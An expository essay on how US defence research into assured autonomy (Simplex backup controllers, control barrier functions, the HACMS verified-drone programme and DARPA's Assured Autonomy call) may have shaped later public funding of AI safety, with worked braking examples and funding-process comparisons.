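# From defence research on assured autonomy to public funding of AI safety

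## What assurance means and how one funder can influence another

AI safety is the field of research concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Governments were late to fund it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a call for work on safe learning systems in 2023, and Britain followed with two funds. Years earlier, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was already paying engineers to show that drones, vehicles and aircraft could steer themselves safely. Did that defence research determine which disciplines governments later funded as AI safety? The choice matters because it settles who works on the problem. Aerospace engineers will respond to a call for proposals built around the mathematics of flight control, but almost none will respond to one built around the inner workings of chatbots.

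### The engineers' vocabulary

Most of the defence work was described as assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial whose lead author works for the US Air Force, defines assurance as justified confidence that a system functions as intended, based on evidence from its development. It distinguishes assurance from verification, which means checking whether engineers built the system right, and validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. The confidence required varies by industry. In commercial aviation, a manufacturer has to address any failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours.

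Confidence that a system does what it should requires a statement of what it should do. A specification is such a statement, precise enough to check. A lift's specification might include the rule that the cabin never moves while its doors are open.

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets its specification. For example, the specification for traffic lights at a crossroads forbids green on both roads at once. A tester can watch the lights for a week and see no clash, whereas a verifier models the controller mathematically and uses a program to check every state the model can reach. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the notation M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M satisfies the property P. Where the surroundings matter, verifiers add a description E of the environment and prove E, M ⊨ P. The proof applies to the real system only if E and M are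 accurate. If an electrician crosses two wires behind the lamps, the proof is still valid for the model, but the real lights can show green on both roads and cars can collide.

Control theory is the mathematics of using feedback to steer a system. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. With equations for how the room warms and cools, a control engineer can calculate whether the temperature will settle or swing. The same kind of equation shows when a machine can no longer avoid breaking a rule. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. Two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, the car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no driver could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from the safe set, the states from which the machine can keep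 satisfying it. A car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and strongest braking a, is in the safe set only if d ≥ v²/2a. At 100 miles per hour, with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 125 metres.

Runtime assurance uses the safe set while the machine is running. It works much like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, who lets the learner drive and brakes only when the car is about to reach a point where braking would come too late. A filter between the main controller and the machine takes in the machine's current state and the controller's proposed command, then passes on a command as close to the proposed one as safety allows. Hobbs and colleagues open with a rescue of this kind. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less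 than ten seconds. A collision avoidance system, which the Air Force had begun fitting in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

This approach is attractive for complicated software because engineers have to verify only the filter. They can replace the main controller, or make it ten times more complex, without repeating the proof. But the guarantee is based on a model of the machine, and it no longer holds when the real machine differs too much from the model. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using a filter as a substitute for having any confidence in the main controller.

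An assurance case turns all this evidence into an argument that an outsider can check. For example, a landlord who wants to show that a flat is safe to let might split the claim into smaller ones about the boiler, the wiring and the stairs, and support each with a dated inspection report. A sceptical tenant then knows which report to dispute. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for would-be bidders on the DARPA programme of that name, similarly describes an assurance case as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence.

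### What machine learning takes away

Sandeep Neema, the DARPA manager who gave that briefing, illustrated the difficulty by comparing two braking systems. In manual brake-by-wire, the driver presses a pedal and an electrical signal, instead of a hydraulic line, works the brakes. Engineers can give assurance for this system because they can specify how much braking each pressure on the pedal should produce and check the design against that. The second system adds a camera, a trained neural network that spots obstacles, and a controller that learns how the car responds, so that the car brakes by itself to avoid a collision. Neema told the bidders that engineers could not provide safety assurance for the second system.

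A neural network lacks two things that conventional assurance relies on: a written design and a complete specification. It learns to recognise pedestrians through a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's answers match its examples. An engineer can print out every one of those numbers and still find no line that corresponds to "pedestrian", so there is nothing to trace back to a requirement. Nor can anyone state in terms of pixels what every pedestrian looks like in rain, at dusk or behind a pushchair, whereas a lift's rule about its doors fits in a sentence. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in production, states that such models have no meaningful functional specification and that engineers may be unable to say what correctness would even mean.

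According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme page, older safety standards also assumed that systems would mainly have a human in the loop and would stop changing once in use. Learning breaks both assumptions. Testing alone would take too long and cost too much to fill the gap. Neema quoted a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars alongside the figures 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

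Engineers can write a specification for the whole machine even when they have none for the network inside it. A car, for example, must not hit things. *Trustworthy AI* recommends reading the M in the formula as the complete vehicle, including the learned model, and the Carnegie Mellon chapter likewise treats safety as a property of the system in its surroundings. This preserves part of the older method, but the proof now needs an accurate description of the street. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists environment modelling and formal specification among five open challenges for such systems. The approach also works best where physics supplies an obvious rule. For a chatbot, someone would first have to define a harmful answer in checkable terms. For problems like this, the engineering disciplines start to look less like the obvious fields to lead work on AI safety, and a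 funder has a real choice about whom to fund.

### Contracts and peer review

DARPA and the NSF make that choice very differently. DARPA, founded in 1958, had about $3.5 billion to spend in fiscal year 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it has no laboratories of its own and hires about 100 programme managers for three to five years at a time. A manager devises a programme, persuades the agency's leadership to back it, chooses who will do the work and can recommend ending it early. Peer review is optional. Windham, in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, calls the process mostly bottom-up because managers develop their ideas in consultation with researchers in the field.

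DARPA judges a proposed programme by a set of questions that George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, drew up. They include what is new in the approach, who would care if it worked and what it would cost. The last, in the version in *DARPA Eight Questions* (2020), is what mid-term and final "exams" will show success. The agency then briefs possible bidders. DARPA (2017) announced the briefing for Assured Autonomy in July 2017, and the notice also appeared on a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world. After the briefing, the agency issues a formal call that divides the work into technical areas.

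DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a later call from the same manager, shows the full pattern. Its four technical areas covered new algorithms, specification and assurance, a demonstration platform, and evaluation, so that teams that had never met would have to fit their work together. DARPA staff judge the bids on technical merit, relevance to the agency's mission and realistic costs, in that order, and may ask outside experts for advice. Winners receive a contract, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction", a flexible agreement exempt from normal procurement rules. They must submit monthly technical and financial reports and should expect site visits.

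DARPA programmes run in phases, with a demonstration at the end of each. Assured Autonomy had one phase of 18 months and two of 15. In *The DARPA Model*, a collection of essays on the agency, a former manager writes that the great difference from the NSF is that teams have to reach milestones for the programme to continue. Companies did 62 per cent of DARPA's research in fiscal year 2020, and universities did 18 per cent.

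The NSF publishes a call, researchers propose projects of their own design, and other researchers judge them. Under *Chapter III* of NSF's 2023 proposal guide, which covers review, a programme officer usually sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. They score it for intellectual merit, its potential to advance knowledge, and for broader impacts, its potential to benefit society. The officer recommends whether to fund the proposal, a division director normally approves the recommendation, and the applicants receive the reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, NSF managers mostly inherit programmes and choose projects largely by the panel's rankings, whereas DARPA's managers create programmes and are accountable for them.

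That gap has since narrowed. In a December 2025 memo, NSF (2025) cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two, allowed a staff member to write one of them in rare cases, and let officers recommend awards without a panel discussion. It cited a 43-day government shutdown and a much smaller workforce. The National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) still held that competition with expert review is the best way to award funds, though it also argued that programme directors should have more say. Neither document affected the NSF's call on safe learning systems, which ran in 2023 and 2024.

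At DARPA, a single manager largely chooses the disciplines when drawing up the technical areas. At the NSF, the people who write the call make part of that choice, and the reviewers make the rest when they decide which proposals look like good science. Defence research could therefore shape an NSF programme through its call or through its reviewers' habits, but only the call leaves much of a public record.

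### Five channels of influence, and what would prove them

A defence programme could influence a civilian fund through people who move between them, shared wording, imitation of DARPA as an agency, researchers whom both pay, and results that change minds.

The most obvious way for ideas to pass from one funder to another is through people. DARPA replaces about a quarter of its managers every year, or some 25 people. Good evidence of influence would be a named person who ran or advised a defence programme and later wrote, directed or reviewed for a civilian one, together with some feature of the civilian fund that matches that person's earlier work. A career history alone is weaker evidence, because DARPA recruits professors, founders and industry researchers, and the Congressional Research Service records a concern that its managers find their successors in the same network of researchers.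 Someone who leaves a university for DARPA and returns four years later may have carried the idea in both directions.

Wording is easier to date. "Safety" and "robustness" are too widely used to trace to one funder, but DARPA defined "learning-enabled component" and "continual assurance" for Assured Autonomy. A learning-enabled component is a part whose behaviour comes from a learning process, and continual assurance is given provisionally at design time and then updated while the system operates. A civilian call that used either phrase in the same sense after 2017 probably took it from DARPA or from researchers DARPA had funded. The NSF named its programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which is a good reason to look further. A funder can also borrow a term without adopting the ideas behind it, so the topics a programme lists are better evidence than its title.

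Governments have copied DARPA as an agency. The Congressional Research Service reports that both IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and ARPA-E, which funds energy research, took it as their model. In any other case, a founding law or official statement that names DARPA would be enough to show that an agency was modelled on it. But copying DARPA's structure has surprisingly little effect on which disciplines an agency funds. ARPA-E adopted DARPA's way of running research and used it for energy projects. At most, an agency on this model gives one manager more of the choice over what to fund, which makes that manager's background worth examining.

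Acknowledgements in papers show which researchers took money from both defence and civilian funders. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges four NSF grants and a research centre that DARPA co-sponsored. But the paper dates from June 2016, a year before DARPA briefed anyone on Assured Autonomy. Both funders were already paying the same group for the same line of thought, so the overlap cannot show which of them led. Stronger evidence would be a defence contract that produced a method or tool, followed by a civilian grant that paid for its next stage.

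Of the ways one funder can influence another, research results come closest to giving the second funder a reason for its choices. The proof would be a civilian funder citing a defence finding to explain why it is funding one thing and not another. DARPA has done this with its own work. In the ANSR call, it credited Assured Autonomy with useful verification and monitoring tools, but said that unreliable learned components triggered the safety fallback so often that the machine could not finish its mission, and gave this as grounds for funding a different kind of AI. Outside defence, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an early agenda for the AI safety field, cites HACMS, DARPA's programme on provably secure software, and seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, as two examples of progress in formal verification. This shows that AI safety researchers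 were paying attention to defence results, but not that a government acted on them.

Similar programmes are weak evidence that one funder influenced another, because both kinds of funder can draw on the same older field. The F-16 system was flying three years before Assured Autonomy began. Neema presented assurance cases to bidders as existing practice, and a slide on estimating confidence in them credited NASA's Ames Research Center. DARPA also takes in ideas from outside. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI for which the agency invited about 200 people from companies, universities and government to workshops in the summer of 2023 to suggest new directions. If NSF and DARPA both request proposals on runtime monitoring, the most likely explanation may be that the same professors talked to both.

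A convincing case for influence therefore needs dates in the right order, a person or document that connects the two programmes, and some feature of the civilian fund that the common background would not have supplied anyway. Disciplines that appear in a civilian fund but in no earlier defence programme are evidence against influence. Some of the funding for work in this common background also comes from outside the military and government. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, paid for the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which found that bringing machine learning up to the standards of safety engineering will take changes in research, training and practice. That conclusion could have appeared in Neema's briefing.

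## To 2017: backup controllers and verified software

Before attention turned to learning systems, engineers had two ways to make a machine dependable when they couldn't trust all of its software. They could run the untrusted program with a simpler one ready to take over, or rewrite the most important parts and prove the new code correct. US defence agencies funded much of the work on both.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

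The first idea grew out of a problem with upgrades. In 1995 Lui Sha was working at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Department of Defense sponsors. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a better way to run a process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Sha and colleagues thought the same caution was keeping outdated computers in defence systems.

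The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output. This protects against a broken computer but not against bugs, because every copy contains the same ones. Voting also makes upgrades either useless or dangerous. If engineers upgrade one computer in three, the two old ones outvote it, and if they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system uses the faulty output.

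Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple backup that engineers have verified. The complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a decision module switches to the backup when the machine gets too close to an unsafe state. The switch depends only on the machine's state, so the two controllers can use different methods and give different commands. Sha and colleagues compared the controllers to the air supplies on an airliner, where an oxygen mask is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but still keeps the passengers alive.

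*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while the other is fast but too complicated to prove. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but never add, alter or delete one. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha pointed out that the argument would still hold if a person did the fast sorting.

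A moving vehicle offers no such check, because nobody can tell from a single steering command whether it is correct. Sha proposed checking the state the command would leave the machine in. The machine carries out the command only if the backup could still recover from that state. Otherwise, the decision module rejects the command and hands control to the backup before the machine leaves the safe set.

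As in other runtime assurance, the complex controller does not need to be verified. According to *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), the parts that do are the backup and the switching logic. Sha added that the computer running them must prevent faults in the complex software from corrupting the backup and ensure that the backup always runs on time. The timing requirement matters more now than it did in 2008. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that neural networks on graphics processors return their answers after highly variable delays. A backup that has to wait for such a network before it gets computing time may act too late.

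Airliners already worked in a similar way. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second can handle. Confidence in the backup came from more than 25 years of use rather than a mathematical proof, so "trusted" can mean different things in different Simplex systems.

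To demonstrate their version, Sha and colleagues used a computer to balance an upright pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, and to add any bugs they liked. They reported that visitors could improve the balancing but not make it worse. A second version used three computers, and even a malicious user with full administrator rights on one of them could not degrade the control. DARPA later set its own attackers a very similar task.

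Civilian agencies also funded this research. The US standards agency NIST and the Office of Naval Research supported the 1995 work, and Sha's 2008 paper acknowledges the NSF, the Navy and Lockheed Martin. The NSF was therefore funding Simplex research 15 years before its call on safe learning systems, so if that call asked for runtime monitoring, the idea need not have come from DARPA.

### Braking for a wall

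The car and the wall from the previous section show how the switching rule works in numbers. For a vehicle at distance d with speed v and strongest braking a, the spare distance is

h = d − v²/(2a)

and the vehicle is in the safe set while h is at or above 0. At 10 metres per second, with brakes of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop. At 25 metres from the wall h is 15, and at 14 metres it is 4.

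In a Simplex design, the backup is a single instruction to brake at 5 metres per second squared until the vehicle stops. This works because, during braking, the distance to the wall, d, and the stopping distance both shrink at the vehicle's current speed, v, so the difference between them, h, does not change. A vehicle that starts braking with h at 0 stops just as it reaches the wall.

The decision module also needs time to act. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the vehicle covers a metre between checks, so the switch has to happen at about 11 metres. If the untrusted controller might be accelerating the vehicle at 5 metres per second squared during that tenth of a second, the switching distance rises to about 12 metres. This possible acceleration is the only information about the untrusted controller that the calculation uses.

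A switch of this kind does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function uses the same h more gently. Adhikary and Dey (2026) describe barrier functions as a way to constrain control commands so that the controller is safe by construction. The rate of change of h must be at least −αh, where α is a number the designer picks. When h is large, the vehicle may use up its spare distance quickly. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which the vehicle may use up that distance, and at h = 0 it may not lose any more.

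Turning that condition into a limit on acceleration takes two steps. Write u for the acceleration, with braking as a negative number. The distance d falls at rate v, and the stopping distance changes at rate vu/a, so h changes at rate −v − vu/a. Requiring this to be at least −αh and rearranging gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α at 1 per second and the speed still 10 metres per second, the limits are:

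| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 15 m | +2.5 m/s² | Speed up a little |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | Hold speed |
| 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² | Brake firmly, or harder |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brake fully |

A runtime assurance filter applies the limit. If the controller commands +1 at 25 metres, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it commands +1 at 14 metres, the filter substitutes −3, the closest command that meets the condition. A larger α delays the intervention. With α at 5, the vehicle can hold its speed until 12 metres. As α rises further, the filter behaves more like the Simplex switch.

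This works only if the assumed braking rate and the measured distance are both correct. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 metres per second squared, the formula still gives h = 0 at 10 metres from the wall, which counts as safe. But the vehicle now needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second, or 16 kilometres an hour. A distance sensor that reads 2 metres too long leads to the same impact speed even if the brakes work as assumed, because the vehicle has only 8 metres left when the filter orders full braking.

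The barrier function leaves some slack. Under the filter, a vehicle approaching at a steady 10 metres per second starts to brake at 20 metres and never has to brake harder than about 3.7 metres per second squared, so the wet brakes would still stop it. If a gate closes 10 metres ahead, there is no slack. Designers can plan for the worst case by assuming the brakes can manage only 4 metres per second squared and subtracting 2 metres from every distance reading. At the same speed, the vehicle then needs a reading of 14.5 metres to be safe, and it often slows down when it doesn't need to.

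Caution can also leave the filter without a workable command. If the reading suddenly drops and h comes out at −2, the formula requires braking at 6 metres per second squared, which the vehicle cannot do. Adhikary and Dey note a related problem in an earlier method, where allowing for tracking errors can leave the optimisation with no solution while the machine is running.

*A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) considers two aircraft that must stay at least 5 miles apart. One flies straight on, and the other can cruise, turn left or turn right. For each manoeuvre, a computer calculates the positions from which the aircraft would come too close. If a position is on all three lists, no available manoeuvre will keep the aircraft far enough apart. Adding a fourth manoeuvre, such as a climb, could shrink this unsafe region but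 not enlarge it. The set of safe positions therefore depends on which manoeuvres the backup controller can perform as well as on physics.

For many systems, no program can calculate this set exactly. Clark and colleagues cite a proof that, even for a very simple class of machines that mix continuous motion with discrete modes, whether the machine can reach a given region is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Engineers therefore use approximations. Counting some safe states as unsafe reduces performance, but counting unsafe states as safe can lead to the loss of the vehicle.

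### The Air Force's certification problem

The Air Force wanted such methods largely to save money. In May 2010 its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, delivered *Technology Horizons*, a plan for research over the next two decades. He put lower operating costs at the top of his list, identified manpower as the largest cost, and recommended far more use of autonomous systems. Even drones needed many people to operate them. According to FlightGlobal, the Air Force's chief of staff had said that keeping a patrol of four MQ-9s in the air took 185.

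According to Dahm, the Air Force could build such systems but could not certify them. A highly adaptive machine can meet so many combinations of inputs that engineers can test only an insignificant fraction of them. Nobody can approve a machine for flight on that basis, he wrote, except for fairly trivial uses. He also feared that adversaries would skip certification and field weapons with greater autonomy first. He expected a solution to take a decade or more.

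Lee Pike, a researcher at Galois, a software company in Oregon, told FlightGlobal that exhaustive software testing would take longer than the age of the universe. He added that spot checks help less with software than with wings, because a small change in airspeed usually produces a small change in lift, while changing one bit in a program can alter everything it does. He thought better verification tools already existed but the aerospace industry did not yet trust them.

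Dahm called this a major challenge for the field of control science, so a funder who accepted his description would turn to control theorists and verification specialists. He was writing about adaptive software in general, before trained neural networks had become the standard example. The abstract of a talk entitled *Trust and Certification of Autonomous Systems*, on a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, quotes his sentence about certification and calls the point well established.

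Runtime assurance looked like a way around the problem. A 2013 study by Clark and colleagues, which the Air Force cleared for release, proposed moving much of the burden of proof from the complex software to the mechanism that bounds it. The term dated from 2002, when Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed a method for advanced flight controls that Clark and colleagues considered similar to Simplex. They listed problems that had to be solved in flight, including untested modes and unexpected encounters with other vehicles. They acknowledged that no common framework yet existed for autonomous vehicles.

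By March 2015, two years before Assured Autonomy, the idea had reached the Defense Department's plans. A briefing by Autonomy COI (2015), a group that coordinated the department's research on autonomy, listed "run time behavior prediction and recovery" and assurance arguments among its goals for testing and verification. Not everyone in the Air Force shared Dahm's emphasis on saving manpower. Mica Endsley, a later chief scientist, wrote in the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* that the service wanted teams of airmen and machines and did not want to design the airman out.

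### HACMS and the proof that attackers could not break

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) addressed the threat from hackers. Its founding programme manager was Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University who later took a post at ARIA, the British research agency behind Safeguarded AI. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the research that prompted it. In 2011, researchers showed that they could take over every computer in a car without touching it. One of their methods was a specially altered song that ran their code when played on the car's CD player.

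DARPA's programme page, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, defines high assurance as functional correctness together with suitable safety and security properties. The programme planned to generate much of the software automatically from formal specifications, with accompanying proofs. Many attacks, including the one with the song, rely on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than a piece of memory can hold and the surplus overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. A proof that code never does this rules out all such attacks, whereas testing lets developers fix only the overflows they find.

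HACMS researchers developed their methods on a vehicle that everyone could inspect, such as an open-source quadcopter, and specialists then applied them to a restricted military counterpart. The aircraft team's military vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two optional pilots. The programme ran in three 18-month phases, and at the end of each the researchers handed their vehicles to a hired team of attackers.

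The attackers, known as the Red Team, came from Draper Laboratory, the security company Assured Information Security, and Oxford University. They had the design documents, all the source code, and six weeks for the security tests on the quadcopter. The rules barred them from touching the vehicle or attacking its hardware, which the researchers assumed to be correct. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once.

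Before any of the new work was done, the Red Team broke into every vehicle. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over flying the quadcopter.

In the first phase, the aircraft team rebuilt the quadcopter's software and renamed it the SMACCMCopter. Galois wrote Ivory, a programming language that allows only memory-safe programs and compiles to C. A companion language, Tower, generated the code that connected the parts and a model of how they fitted together. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools that used this model to check properties of the whole system and to construct assurance cases. By the end of the phase, the copter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and most of its original functions.

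The team proved that the copter was memory-safe, that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message the copter received. The last proof does not cover messages blocked by jamming. After six weeks the Red Team had not broken in.

The second phase tested something closer to a real aircraft, where engineers can rarely replace all the software. The team added an unverified camera program that ran on Linux and contained it using seL4, a kernel from NICTA, an Australian research organisation later called Data61. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so an attacker who takes it over usually controls the whole computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it as small as possible. They proved that its code does what its specification requires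 and that it can divide a computer into partitions whose programs cannot interfere with one another. The team put the camera program in one partition and the critical software, including the radio link to the ground, in another.

This time the Red Team received administrator access to the camera's partition and could run any code there, just as Sha's visitors could rewrite the pendulum controller. It could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In one test it launched its attack from inside the copter during flight and destroyed the camera program, but the copter kept flying. The Little Bird flew 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

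The third phase gave both aircraft a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a set area. The geofence is a form of runtime assurance, and a formally verified kernel protects it. Fisher and colleagues report that neither hostile software loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor a camera infected before delivery could force the Little Bird out of its zone.

Some of the same people had worked on the earlier methods. Pike, who had warned about testing in 2010 and co-written the 2013 study on runtime assurance, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Ivory and Tower. Sha's 2008 collaborators included Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, who later co-wrote the paper on Resolute, the HACMS tool for assurance cases. HACMS also depended on work from outside the American defence world. Fisher and colleagues say that seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler built by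 Xavier Leroy at the French institute INRIA, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. DARPA put such pieces into vehicles and paid people to attack them.

Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the HACMS programme's success led Congress to include a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act directing the Defense Department to study the programme's tools.

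### What the proofs cost and what they left out

Proofs on this scale take years of work. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its proof runs to about 480,000 lines. The kernel took two person-years to design and write and eleven to prove correct (not counting nine spent improving the tools). At that rate, a million lines of code would need 1,100 person-years of proof. CompCert took less work, with three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof together. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a compiler is easier to specify, since its output only has to mean the same as its input, and that it divides easily into stages. They cite a 2006 study that estimated there were fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

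Automatic checking needs fewer experts, but it faces the problem that worried Dahm, the huge number of possible states. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, describes an Oxford program that checked all 1.2 trillion states of a model in five hours on 64 machines. A system of forty on-off switches has about as many states, and adding ten more switches would multiply the work by about a thousand.

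Fisher and colleagues concluded that engineers should not try to verify all of a vehicle's software, because most of it can stay unverified if a small verified part keeps faults in the rest from spreading. Sha had reached the same conclusion about controllers, although he was concerned with bugs rather than the attackers that HACMS was meant to stop.

A correct proof can also miss bugs if its assumptions are wrong. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers after testing them on random programs. A few were in CompCert, all in parts that its proof had assumed were correct, including one in the model of the hardware. He found none in the verified middle section after about six processor-years of testing. The results are good evidence that the proof worked and that its assumptions needed testing too.

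The Red Team found the same kind of gap in the HACMS vehicles. It agreed with Fisher and colleagues that the researchers had achieved an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but its report lists weaknesses that remained. The programme had ruled many aspects of communications security out of scope early on, and the finished vehicles had vulnerabilities there. Some users misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed and could believe their systems were safer than they were. The Red Team's list is the better guide to the limits, because the team was hired to attack the vehicles, while Fisher and colleagues led the programme.

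The most telling faults were in the specifications. Draper Laboratory reports a geofence violation on one of the aircraft, without saying which, and a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its deceleration badly. The second is the braking example with the wrong value of a. Causing the crash did not require breaking the software, which correctly followed a specification that assumed different brakes.

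The unverified camera program illustrates the limits of these methods in 2017. The aircraft team proved that the program could not interfere with the flight controls, then let the attackers wreck the program. The team did not try to prove anything about what the program saw. That is enough for an aircraft that can fly without its camera, but a car that steers by its camera cannot drive without the camera's software, so isolating that software is not enough. Where the software is a trained network, which DARPA would soon call a learning-enabled component, engineers have to show something about the network itself or about what the car does when the network is wrong.

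## 2017: Assured Autonomy and proofs about neural networks

DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in August 2017 to fund work on both. DARPA (2017) explained that existing safety standards, written mainly for machines with a human in the loop, prescribe a development process, with tests at the end to show that the product complies. If the machine keeps learning after delivery, it may no longer behave as it did in those tests.

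One alternative, much discussed for self-driving cars, was to show that the machine has no more accidents than the human it replaces. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was as safe. The fleet would have to start again after a major software update. DARPA considered such trials impractical and thought simulation gave little confidence about rare disasters.

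Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, preferred to start from explicit goals. Engineers would state what the system must do and must never do, then collect evidence that it meets those goals, and the degree of assurance would change as the system changed. Part of this approach came from the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* quotes the board's 2016 report, which called for trustworthiness at design time and a capacity to deal with "inevitable variations in operational trustworthiness" at run time. DARPA's announcement contains nearly the same sentence. So before any researcher bid, the programme already had its main division, between what engineers can show before a system is deployed and what software has to check afterwards.

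### What DARPA asked for

Neema's programme page defines "learning-enabled component" broadly, to include classifiers trained on labelled pictures, controllers that learned by trial and error, and software that estimates how a vehicle responds to its controls. DARPA wanted tools that would work for all of them, so it did not tie the programme to neural networks.

Continual assurance depends on evidence that can stop applying. For example, engineers might show that an unmanned ship's camera software recognises other vessels in clear weather. Neema called this conditional evidence, because it supports the safety argument only while its condition holds. If fog sets in, a monitor on the ship should detect it, remove that evidence from the argument and report lower confidence, so that the ship can slow down.

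Neema's office issued the formal call on 18 August and gave bidders about nine weeks. It had four technical areas:

- Design for assurance covered languages for describing systems with learned parts, formal verification that scales to them, and simulations that provoke behaviour nobody expected.
- Assurance monitoring and control covered learning algorithms that respect safety limits, and monitors that enforce those limits or detect when the inputs have drifted away from the training data.
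- Dynamic assurance covered assurance cases in a form that a computer can re-evaluate while the machine runs.
- The fourth area paid companies or laboratories to provide vehicles, simulators and test problems.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017) summarised another aim of the call, to make learning algorithms inherently safe by building safety constraints into the learning process. This gave machine learning researchers a place in the programme, but most of the work belonged to formal verification, control theory and safety engineering. None of the four areas focused on finding out what a network had learned.

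The rules pushed these fields to work together. An organisation that supplied a vehicle could not also develop the assurance methods, even as a subcontractor. Teams that developed methods had to plan to apply them to two different vehicles, so that DARPA could see whether a tool worked outside the setting it was designed for. The vehicles had to be unclassified, and DARPA intended to make the tools public.

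Neema also showed bidders a set of targets, which he labelled as illustrations:

| Measure | 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that engineers can verify at design time | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Extra computing for monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
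| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

A dimension here is one of the numbers needed to describe the system's state. The car heading for a wall has two, its distance and its speed. An aircraft has about twelve, for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, so the best methods in 2017 could handle roughly one aircraft with no learned parts. Bidders had to propose their own measures of this kind and explain how they would raise the scale by a factor of ten.

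Neema's hypothetical test vehicle was an unmanned ship that follows another vessel while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In the first phase, its learned component would recognise other vessels. In the second, it would learn the tactics of the vessel it was following and choose its own course. In the third, it would learn how both ships move. The third phase is the hardest to assure, because a ship that learns its own dynamics is revising the model on which a safety proof depends.

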